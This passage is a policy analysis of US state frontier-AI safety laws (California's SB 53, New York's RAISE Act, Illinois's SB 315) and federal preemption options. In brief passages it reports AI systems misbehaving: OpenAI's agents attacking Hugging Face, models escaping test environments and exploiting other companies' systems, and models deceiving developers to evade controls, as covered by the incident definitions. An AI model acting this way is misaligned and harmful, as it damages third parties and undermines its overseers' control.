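| Registration with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws are milder than SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a stricter version of SB 53. None of them bans the release of a dangerous model or requires the developer to build a way to shut it down. Their fines are also much lower. For a developer that just meets the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. SB 1047 would have allowed fines at least ten times as high for a first violation that caused harm.

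### What New York and Illinois copied

Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, report that New York took many passages of the act directly from California's SB 53. New York's legislature also repeated California's finding that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice.

The Illinois bill evidently drew on both California's law and New York's. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic in its framework, while New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the RAISE Act, requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The Illinois General Assembly used California's wording for the framework but chose New York's 72-hour deadline. The Illinois fines listed by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, also match New York's.

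New York's law is a little stricter than California's. Besides the shorter deadline and higher fines for repeat violations, it creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further disclosure rules and charge developers for its costs. But it is much weaker than the bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025. According to Phillips-Robins and Singer, the original bill would have barred developers from deploying in New York any model that posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury, and it had broader incident reporting and higher fines. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53. She didn't publicly explain why, but Phillips-Robins and Singer think she probably expected the industry to resist the revised version less.

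California's example therefore seems to have made New York's law weaker than it might have been. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* called the RAISE Act the better model because it required reasonable safety protocols. Hochul signed the bill the next month on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended law does not include that requirement. Without SB 53 as an example, however, she might have vetoed the original bill, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and left New York without a law.

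Illinois took a bigger step by requiring audits, which California and New York had both considered and dropped. A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, a delay that the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said would give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required audits. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, two years sooner than California's would have.

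Under the Illinois bill, a developer must hire an outside auditor every year, give it access to unredacted documents, and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass.

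### How much of this came from California

Laws can be similar without one having copied another. The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. CSIS argues that state laws, the EU's code of practice and companies' own policies developed together, because many of the same people worked on them. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led a working group on the European code. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani worked on both the code and the report that Newsom commissioned after his veto.

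This is a good reason not to credit California with the general idea of safety frameworks. But it doesn't explain why whole sentences match, or why New York changed which developers its law covered. MultiState notes that the RAISE Act originally applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. New York replaced that test with California's $500 million revenue threshold, and Illinois then used the same figure.

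The copying also happened very fast. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That was 13 days before SB 53 took effect, so New York could not have learned from California's experience with the law. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 about six months after SB 53 took effect, which is still very early to judge it. The argument for state experiments assumes that legislators copy laws that have worked, but both states acted when there was little or no evidence of whether SB 53 worked.

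R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* gives an example of how the spread of California's rules can go wrong. In 2025 California required large online platforms to label AI-generated content. Newsom asked the legislature to fix the law over privacy concerns before it took effect, but by then the idea had spread to New York, Florida and Virginia. R Street is a persistent critic of state AI laws and chose a case that suits its argument, but there is a real danger that states will copy a law before its flaws are fixed.

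The frontier laws may also share mistakes. All three states set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and if that is too high, all three laws will cover too few models. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above the threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. CSIS concluded that in practice the laws would cover only those two developers, while Brookings counted five to eight. Either count could be wrong, because companies seldom publish how much computing power they used. The EU's main threshold is ten times lower, and about 15 more models fell between the two thresholds. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that a size threshold could miss dangerous models, but the law he signed a year later also uses one.

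All three states also use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which decides what developers must report. It covers four things:

- theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
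- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how narrow this definition is. Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage on the scale of $1 billion, so probably only the last item could apply, and OpenAI could dispute whether its agents' behavior met every part of it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack in November, relying mainly on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). A legal fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that both claims were untested.

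### The states that have not followed

Two of the other 49 states, New York and Illinois, have passed a law like California's SB 53. For comparison, FREOPP's *AI Regulation Is Coming to Your State* counted 1,561 AI bills in 45 states by March 2026. California, New York and Illinois have about a fifth of the country's population, and all three have Democratic governors. With only two adopters, we can't say much about which states copy California or why.

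Of the other pending bills, Massachusetts's S. 2630 is the closest to SB 53. According to CSIS's comparison, it has the same revenue threshold, the same definition of a catastrophe and the same 15-day deadline, and it leaves outside audits optional. If it passes, it will be a clear case of copying, but it will add nothing to what developers already do for California.

Michigan's H.B. 4668 is less like SB 53. Sarah Lightner, a Republican state representative, introduced it in 2025, before California passed SB 53. It would require audits but let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. It would apply to developers that spent over $100 million on computing in the past year, and to models that cost more than $5 million. CSIS thinks the $5 million threshold was meant to cover cheap but capable models such as DeepSeek's R1. If Michigan passes the bill, that will be stronger evidence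 that states want to regulate frontier AI than that they are following California.

Illinois considered a very different bill, SB 3444, before it passed SB 315. SB 3444 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, 2026) would have protected a developer from liability for critical harms it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements. A state trying to attract developers with lenient rules might have chosen SB 3444, but Illinois chose SB 315, which requires audits. This is mild evidence against a race to the bottom, although neither bill was likely to attract a developer's headquarters to Illinois.

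Federal pressure complicates the comparison. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that threatened to withhold federal money from states with AI laws his administration considered too burdensome. Dunne writes that the order got legislation rolled back or narrowed in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but not in the three states with frontier laws. Phillips-Robins and Singer had listed Utah and Michigan as states with bills resembling SB 53. They also note that a leaked draft of the order named SB 53 as a burdensome law, but the published version did not. States may therefore have copied SB 53 partly because it seemed safe from federal attack. If so, the administration helped spread a mild law and discouraged stricter ones.

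Lawyers disagree about whether the result is a patchwork. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) say in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Illinois law adds to one. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. For frontier developers, MultiState's description seems more accurate, because the laws rarely conflict. A developer that writes a detailed framework, reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor will satisfy the main requirements of all three. It still has to send similar reports to three states and register in two.

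### What developers have changed

Developers can't limit the effect of SB 53's most visible duty to California, because the law requires them to publish their frameworks on a public website that people in any state can read.

Other parts of the law do stay in California. Developers send the incident reports and the summaries about internal use to its officials, not to those in other states. This gives other states a reason to pass their own laws even if every developer follows SB 53 nationwide. It may also explain why New York and Illinois largely copied California's rules for public frameworks but went further on incident reports, where a state still gains from having its own law.

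Dunne expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as he says companies do when they apply the GDPR worldwide. That comparison is weaker than he suggests, because Frankenreiter found that most American websites did not extend the GDPR's protections to Americans. But Dunne's prediction is more plausible for safety frameworks than for privacy rights, because a company gains very little from having a different framework for each state.

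At least one developer, Anthropic, has named SB 53 as its reason for publishing a framework. It released the compliance framework in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, as a separate voluntary policy. The law therefore led to a new public document, although much of what it described was already company practice. Having two documents also lets a company make ambitious promises in the voluntary one and more cautious promises in the one the state can enforce.

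Most large developers had made similar promises before any state required them. CSIS notes that 20 AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which included publishing a safety framework. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect five months before SB 53. A developer that published a framework in early 2026 might have done so for California, for Europe, or because it had already promised to. State law probably matters more for a company like Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code of practice, though the AI Act still applies to Meta in Europe.

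Voluntary promises left large gaps in what companies reported. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risks, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism or cyberterrorism. A law requiring the other four to report such tests would increase disclosure, but SB 53 doesn't quite require that. It makes large developers summarize the assessments they carry out under their own frameworks, and Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a company could comply by writing that it does almost nothing about these risks.

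SB 53's clearest effect is that companies can now face legal penalties for breaking their own safety commitments. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only in certain cases. A year earlier, the dispute would have been about OpenAI's reputation, but now the attorney general could in theory seek a fine. However, a developer can avoid such disputes by making its framework vaguer.

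Companies may also come to treat the reports as a formality. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* notes that developers must file summaries about internal use every quarter even if nothing has changed, and cautions that officials may miss real warnings among them. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that neither California nor New York has explained how officials should analyze the reports.

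### Two company strategies

OpenAI, which argued in 2024 that states should leave frontier AI to the federal government, now encourages states to pass laws, as long as the laws match. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, calls this "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) writes that a federal law would be best, but that states can create a national standard in practice by passing matching laws. The core elements he lists are a public safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He credits California with the first version, New York with showing that other states could adopt it, and Illinois with adding the audits.

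Lehane warns states not to go much further. He fears that "policy creep" would produce a patchwork of state rules that wastes developers' resources. He thinks states should leave national security decisions and highly technical reviews to federal experts, but he wants them to keep experimenting in other fields, including child safety, energy and education about AI.

Anthropic has reportedly pushed instead for each new state law to be stricter than the last. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic supported SB 53 and that OpenAI did not endorse it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said at the time that federal standards were still important to prevent a patchwork, so the two companies want a similar outcome. They differ over whether the states should settle on one standard now or keep raising it until Congress acts.

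So far it is hard to tell the strategies apart by their results. Illinois's audit requirement goes beyond the earlier laws, which fits Anthropic's approach, but Lehane immediately included it in OpenAI's standard. Anthropic's proposals have also not always been strict. CSIS compared Anthropic's 2025 model for legislation with eight other frameworks and found it among the lightest. It lacked the security measures that all the others included.

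Both companies' behavior fits Vogel's original explanation of the California effect, that firms already meeting a standard want their rivals to meet it too. Anthropic made almost the same point about SB 53 in a statement quoted in Value the Markets' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures*, praising the law for creating "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional".

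Critics see this as companies choosing their own rules. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, points out that OpenAI's president helps fund a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited money on elections) that wants federal law to override state AI laws. She argues that OpenAI's positions are consistent because the company wants to write the rules, whichever government adopts them. This criticism has some force, since all three laws let each developer set its own limits and, as CSIS found, the strictest state bills failed.

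A rule that the best companies already meet can still improve the others, as the Future of Life Institute's results suggest, and a legal duty is harder to abandon than a voluntary policy. The American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three laws calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can and transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. Stan also reports that OpenAI has asked California to toughen a state law it once fought, which a company that only wanted to keep the rules weak would not do.

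These replies are a better argument for passing a first law than for stopping at one. If states agree to match one another's laws, a state that learns that frameworks are too vague will hesitate to fix the problem alone, because its law would no longer match. OpenAI's standard has changed once, when Illinois added audits. It would need to keep changing for reverse federalism to produce a race to the top.

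### California's 2026 bills and the November proposal

California has since begun to go beyond that standard. In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills about outside review of AI systems. SB 813 lets the state recognize independent organizations that assess AI systems for risk. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

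Neither bill makes a developer hire an auditor, but both could help Illinois, which will need qualified auditors by 2028. If California's registry works, developers may hire auditors listed there for Illinois. California would then have helped meet the demand for audits that Illinois created, without either state planning it.

Newsom also signed an executive order in September that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including a way to shut models down (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). A few months earlier, CSIS had concluded that the shutdown idea had lost support, since none of the newer state bills included it.

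The order led to a set of proposals on November 18, 2026. As Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes them, they would change SB 53's approach in four ways:

- The state would set baseline safety standards, instead of letting each company choose its own.
- Developers would undergo independent testing while they train, develop and deploy models.
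- The state could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency.
- The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Developers would also have to report most incidents within 48 hours, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). The proposals are not yet law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

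California set a 15-day deadline, New York and Illinois cut it to 72 hours, and California now proposes 48 hours. California also dropped mandatory audits, Illinois adopted them, and California now wants independent testing that goes further. This sequence may reflect a race to the top, but a simpler explanation is that AI became visibly more dangerous. The governor's office justified the proposals by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in other companies' systems. California might have proposed the same rules even if New York and Illinois had done nothing.

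The proposals would also test California's influence much better than SB 53 has. The cost of training a separate model for one state has hardly mattered so far, because the existing laws mainly require documents that large developers already produce. Standards for training and a cap on self-improvement could change the models themselves, in ways that developers would not choose. They also go well beyond OpenAI's three core elements, and Lehane has argued that states should not conduct highly technical reviews. For the first time, New York and Illinois would have to decide whether to follow California on rules that the industry may oppose.

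## Ways to divide authority between states and the nation

Even if Congress passes a frontier AI law, California, New York and Illinois could keep much of their own legislation. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) looked at how Congress had dealt with earlier technologies, from aircraft to genetically modified food. They found that Congress rarely took over a whole field and usually divided the work with the states. It can divide authority in several ways, each of which corrects a different mistake.

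### Floors, ceilings and bans

A federal floor corrects states that regulate too little, and a ceiling corrects states that regulate too much. In the earlier example, a unit of safety cost 30 and the best level for the country was 70. A state with 12 percent of the benefit and 30 percent of the cost chose 25. If it bore only 5 percent of the cost, it would choose 87.5. The table shows the country's net benefit in each case, assuming that developers follow the state's rule everywhere.

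| Federal law | Cautious state (would choose 25) | Strict state (would choose 87.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,438 | 2,297 |
| Floor at 70 | 2,450 | 2,297 |
| Ceiling at 70 | 1,438 | 2,450 |
| Single national standard at 70 | 2,450 | 2,450 |
| Single national standard at 20 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Ban on state rules with no national standard | 0 | 0 |

A single standard is best if Congress sets it correctly, but a weak one is worse than no federal law. A weak floor of 20 would do no harm, because both states already exceed it. But a floor doesn't help if Congress is too strict. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that critics blame two national regulators, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration, for slowing innovation. People who want national rules because they expect them to be lighter may be disappointed.

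A ban on state rules helps only when a state's rule does the country more harm than good, like the fairness rule in an earlier example. Even the strict state's rule in the table is much better than no rule. If California tends to do too little about catastrophic risks, as the shares test suggests, a ban would make it do even less.

The moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 was a ban of this kind. For ten years, it would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI. Its supporters cut it to five years, exempted laws that don't single out AI, and tied it to federal broadband money (Bullock 2025, *AI Federalism*). In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill.

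Many supporters of the moratorium said Congress would write national rules later. Bullock thinks the moratorium would have made that less likely, because Congress would have had less reason to agree on them once the state laws were gone. He considers it legitimate that Congress barred state rules on airline "rates, routes, or services" in 1978 while also cutting federal regulation. But Congress had decades of experience with airlines by then, and it kept state laws on lost luggage, airport zoning and many other matters.

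An attempt to add preemption to a defense bill in late 2025 also failed, and President Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws that December. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so he directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money. Like a ban, these measures push states only towards regulating less.

### The case for one national standard

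When Congress has preempted state laws, it has usually replaced them with federal rules. In the late 1980s, for example, many states were considering their own rules on food labels, and manufacturers asked Congress to step in. State leaders feared that federal rules would be weak. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the deal worked because Congress wrote tough rules and let states enforce them but not change them.

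They conclude that Congress is most likely to act when an industry fears a growing number of state rules more than any single federal rule. This is a practical argument for a federal ceiling, because a floor leaves the state rules in place and so gives companies less reason to support it.

Congress has also used a ceiling against a single state. A 2014 Vermont law required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a law replacing it with a far weaker national standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins think such a step makes sense only if the state's rule is unusual, badly flawed and likely to become the national rule in practice. In September 2025 they found no state AI law that met all three conditions.

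California may soon come closer if it adopts Newsom's November proposals, because its rules will then be unusually strict and developers may have to follow some of them for every model. But people will disagree about whether those rules are flawed. Most experts thought genetically modified food was no riskier than other food, and there is no similar agreement about frontier AI.

The law on car emissions is a compromise between one national standard and fifty state standards. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules for new cars but let California apply for permission to set its own. Carmakers could manage two standards, but not more. A similar arrangement would be less of a compromise for AI because developers would probably follow California's training rules everywhere. Giving one state permission could therefore amount to letting it regulate the whole country.

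### Dividing by subject

Fu and Phillips-Robins suggest that Congress start with a line between the development of models and their use, which is nearly the same line that Frazier drew. They add that states know more about their own markets in fields such as housing and insurance.

The Great American AI Act draft, which six House members from both parties released in June 2026, was a detailed attempt at this division. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have preempted state laws on model development but not those on use or deployment. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* adds that it would not have preempted laws of general applicability, so state rules on companion chatbots, for example, would have remained in force.

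In return, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the draft with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Her office wrote that the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could still have enforced the federal version, much as states enforce food labels.

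Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that it would do more harm than good unless Congress changed it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preempting state laws a "generational mistake" because Congress has so often failed to act when states did.

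The line between development and use is also hard to draw. New York's original RAISE Act banned deploying unreasonably risky models, but a developer might have had to change how it trained a model to comply. Courts have faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Bullock explains that they blocked state laws on how companies build and run nuclear plants, as well as laws motivated by concerns about radiation, but left many other state laws on the plants in force. If courts also looked at the purpose of AI laws, a state couldn't avoid preemption by rewriting a safety rule as a rule about sales.

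Bullock would have Congress preempt state law only on subjects where it sets its own rules. If a federal law covered whistleblowers and transparency, it would replace only those parts of SB 53. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, was closer to this approach. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that liked the bill, described it as overriding new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while generally leaving use and deployment to the states.

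Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposes a different division. His plan would create federal transparency rules slightly stronger than those in state laws and, in exchange, block state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health for three years. Bullock praises the plan for being clear about which laws it would block but finds the mental health category too broad. The trade may make political sense, but it would take away some of the state powers that are easiest to defend, because Oates's theory would leave harms that are mostly local, such as discrimination, to the states.

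### Time limits and gaps

Congress can also preempt state laws for a limited time, such as the three years in the Great American AI Act draft. A time limit lets states act again if the federal rules fail, and it makes Congress reconsider a decision it made with little experience. Authority over electricity took much longer to settle. Homes began using electricity in the 1880s, but Congress did not give federal regulators power over interstate wholesale sales until 1935, and it left retail sales to the states.

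Bullock favors time limits but suspects three years is too long for AI. ChatGPT was not yet three years old when he wrote in November 2025. He thinks two years might work for narrow categories of state law.

A temporary ban can also become permanent. In 1998 Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years. It then extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would copy much of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the states. It would also require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's successor to the AI Safety Institute, to evaluate frontier models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline.

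The institute's bigger worry is that preemption could take effect immediately, while the evaluations depend on methods and auditors that don't exist yet. The country would then have no working law at either level. In the first example of spillovers, where a unit of safety cost 6, California's rule was worth 3,450 to the country and the ideal national rule 4,418. If those are yearly figures, each year with no rule loses 3,450, and the national rule later gains only 968 a year over California's, so it would take more than ten years to make up for a three-year gap.

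Congress could avoid the gap by letting each state duty lapse only when its federal replacement is working. Supporters of preemption might object that a slow agency could then leave the patchwork of state laws in place for years. That is a real drawback, but a small one for now, because the three state laws require nearly the same things.

### Equivalence clauses

The three states have already prepared for a federal law. Each of their frontier laws has an equivalence clause, which lets a developer meet a comparable federal standard in place of the state's own. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes how the clauses work:

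1. A state agency identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's requirement.
2. A developer that wants to use the federal standard files a declaration with the state.
3. The developer then meets the state's requirement by following the federal standard. If it breaks the federal standard, it also breaks state law.

California and New York apply this only to reports of serious incidents. Illinois also applies it to safety frameworks and outside audits, which take up much more of a developer's time.

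An equivalence clause reduces duplication without weakening protection, since a much weaker federal standard wouldn't qualify. It also lets the state help enforce federal rules by acting when a developer breaks them. States also have a legal motive for including these clauses. A court can find that a state law conflicts with federal law even when Congress says nothing about preemption, and Morrison Foerster thinks the clauses make such a ruling less likely.

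The drawback for developers is that state officials decide what counts as equivalent, and three agencies may decide differently. The Great American AI Act draft shows how hard the decision could be. Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident was broader than the states' because it did not require actual harm. But the draft also left out models that deceive their developers to evade controls, which the states include. Officials in Albany and Sacramento could reasonably disagree about whether the definitions are equivalent.

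An equivalence clause also can't stop a state from regulating too much. A state with an unusually strict rule can keep it by finding that no federal standard is strict enough. So these clauses work well alongside a federal floor, but they won't satisfy people who want a ceiling.

### When state and federal rules cancel out

A state rule that is stricter than a federal one can achieve almost nothing. In the best-known case, California and 13 other states planned in the 2000s to limit the greenhouse gases that new cars emit per mile. Federal standards already set a minimum for the average fuel economy of the cars each carmaker sold nationwide.

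Suppose federal law limits a carmaker's average emissions to 300 grams per mile, and the company sells 40 percent of its cars in states with a stricter limit of 270. It can let its cars elsewhere average 320, and its national average will still be 300. New cars are then cleaner in the strict states and dirtier in the others, with no benefit to the climate.

Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2009), in *Unintended Consequences from Nested State & Federal Regulations*, simulated how carmakers and buyers would respond between 2009 and 2020. At first, higher emissions elsewhere offset nearly 80 percent of the reduction from new cars in the strict states, and they offset more than 70 percent throughout the period. Most of the offset came from new cars in other states, but some came from used cars, because higher new-car prices led people to keep old cars longer.

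The offset was incomplete partly because some carmakers already did better than the federal standard required, so the standard didn't constrain them. Better technology hardly helped, because it made the federal standard easier to meet and so let carmakers sell more large cars. Moving factories played no part, since the limits depended on where buyers registered their cars. A state can therefore lose most of the benefit of its rule even when it prevents companies from escaping it.

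Goulder and colleagues (2012) reported that the offsets roughly doubled the cost per ton of emissions avoided. *Interactions between State and Federal Climate Change Policies* (Goulder and Stavins, 2012) gives the later estimate, an offset of about 65 percent through new cars elsewhere and another 5 percent through used cars.

These are forecasts of a policy the states never carried out as planned. In May 2009 the Obama administration agreed to tighten the national standard, and the states gave up the first phase of their own. Goulder and Stavins think the states' effort helped bring about the tighter federal rule, which avoided most of the offset. They add that this doesn't show the stricter standard was the best for the country.

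They find that state and federal rules cancel out when two conditions hold. The state must require more of companies than federal law does, and federal law must let those companies do less in other states to compensate. Frontier AI laws often meet the first condition but so far not the second. For example, if Illinois makes a developer hire an auditor, that doesn't allow the developer to skip a safety report elsewhere.

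A state that limits the growth of AI might not slow it nationally. Suppose Congress capped the total computing power that American companies could use for training and let them trade shares of it. If California then made its developers use less, they could sell their unused shares to companies in Texas, and the national total would stay the same. No current bill appears to include such a scheme, but some would let the government limit how fast AI advances. Applying those limits to each model separately would avoid the problem.

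Federal prices also avoid this problem. Under a national carbon tax, the tax on a ton of emissions in Ohio stays the same whatever California does, so cuts in California don't make pollution cheaper elsewhere. Liability works somewhat like a price on harm. If federal law made developers pay for the damage their models cause, a state could add stricter rules without weakening anyone else's incentive to avoid harm.

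AI rules might still offset each other because experts are scarce. If Illinois and the federal government both require audits, they will compete for the same few auditors, and a poorly designed state audit could pull auditors from more useful work. Nobody has measured this effect, and it should shrink as more auditors enter the field.

### Where the proposals stand

The table shows how each major proposal would treat state laws, and where it stood in early December 2026.

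| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Ban, with no national standard | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1, in July 2025 |
| Executive order | Lawsuits and threats to funding | Signed in December 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | Three-year ceiling on laws about model development, with a national standard | Discussion draft of June 2026, partly turned into the FRONTIER Act |
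| OpenAI's blueprint | National standard based on state laws, then preemption | Company proposal of June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, first version | National standard that overrides new state laws on certain subjects | Introduced in July 2026, since revised |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Proposed by Trahan, not passed |
| MONITOR Act | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, not passed |
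| SAFE AI Act | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to start again, though Democrats will then be in control and may well revive the last three.

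None of those three would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable political shift. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while MONITOR would require federal approval before a developer could release an advanced model. SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies, set safety standards, and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research.

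If a national standard were as strict as SAFE's, few states would want to go further, so the choice between a floor and a ceiling might matter less at first. It could matter a great deal later if a new administration weakened the standard. A floor would let states keep or restore stricter rules, while a ceiling would leave every state with the weaker one. This danger appears in Besley and Coate's model, where a national rule depends on who controls the legislature.

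Leaving state laws in place gives the Republicans and developers who care most about uniformity less reason to support a federal law. Obernolte, who led the first FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. The first bill's sponsors gave avoiding a patchwork as a reason for its uniform standards, according to a summary cited in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

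SAFE would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt dangerous AI work, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. It would not preempt stronger state laws, so developers would still have to follow those laws during that time.
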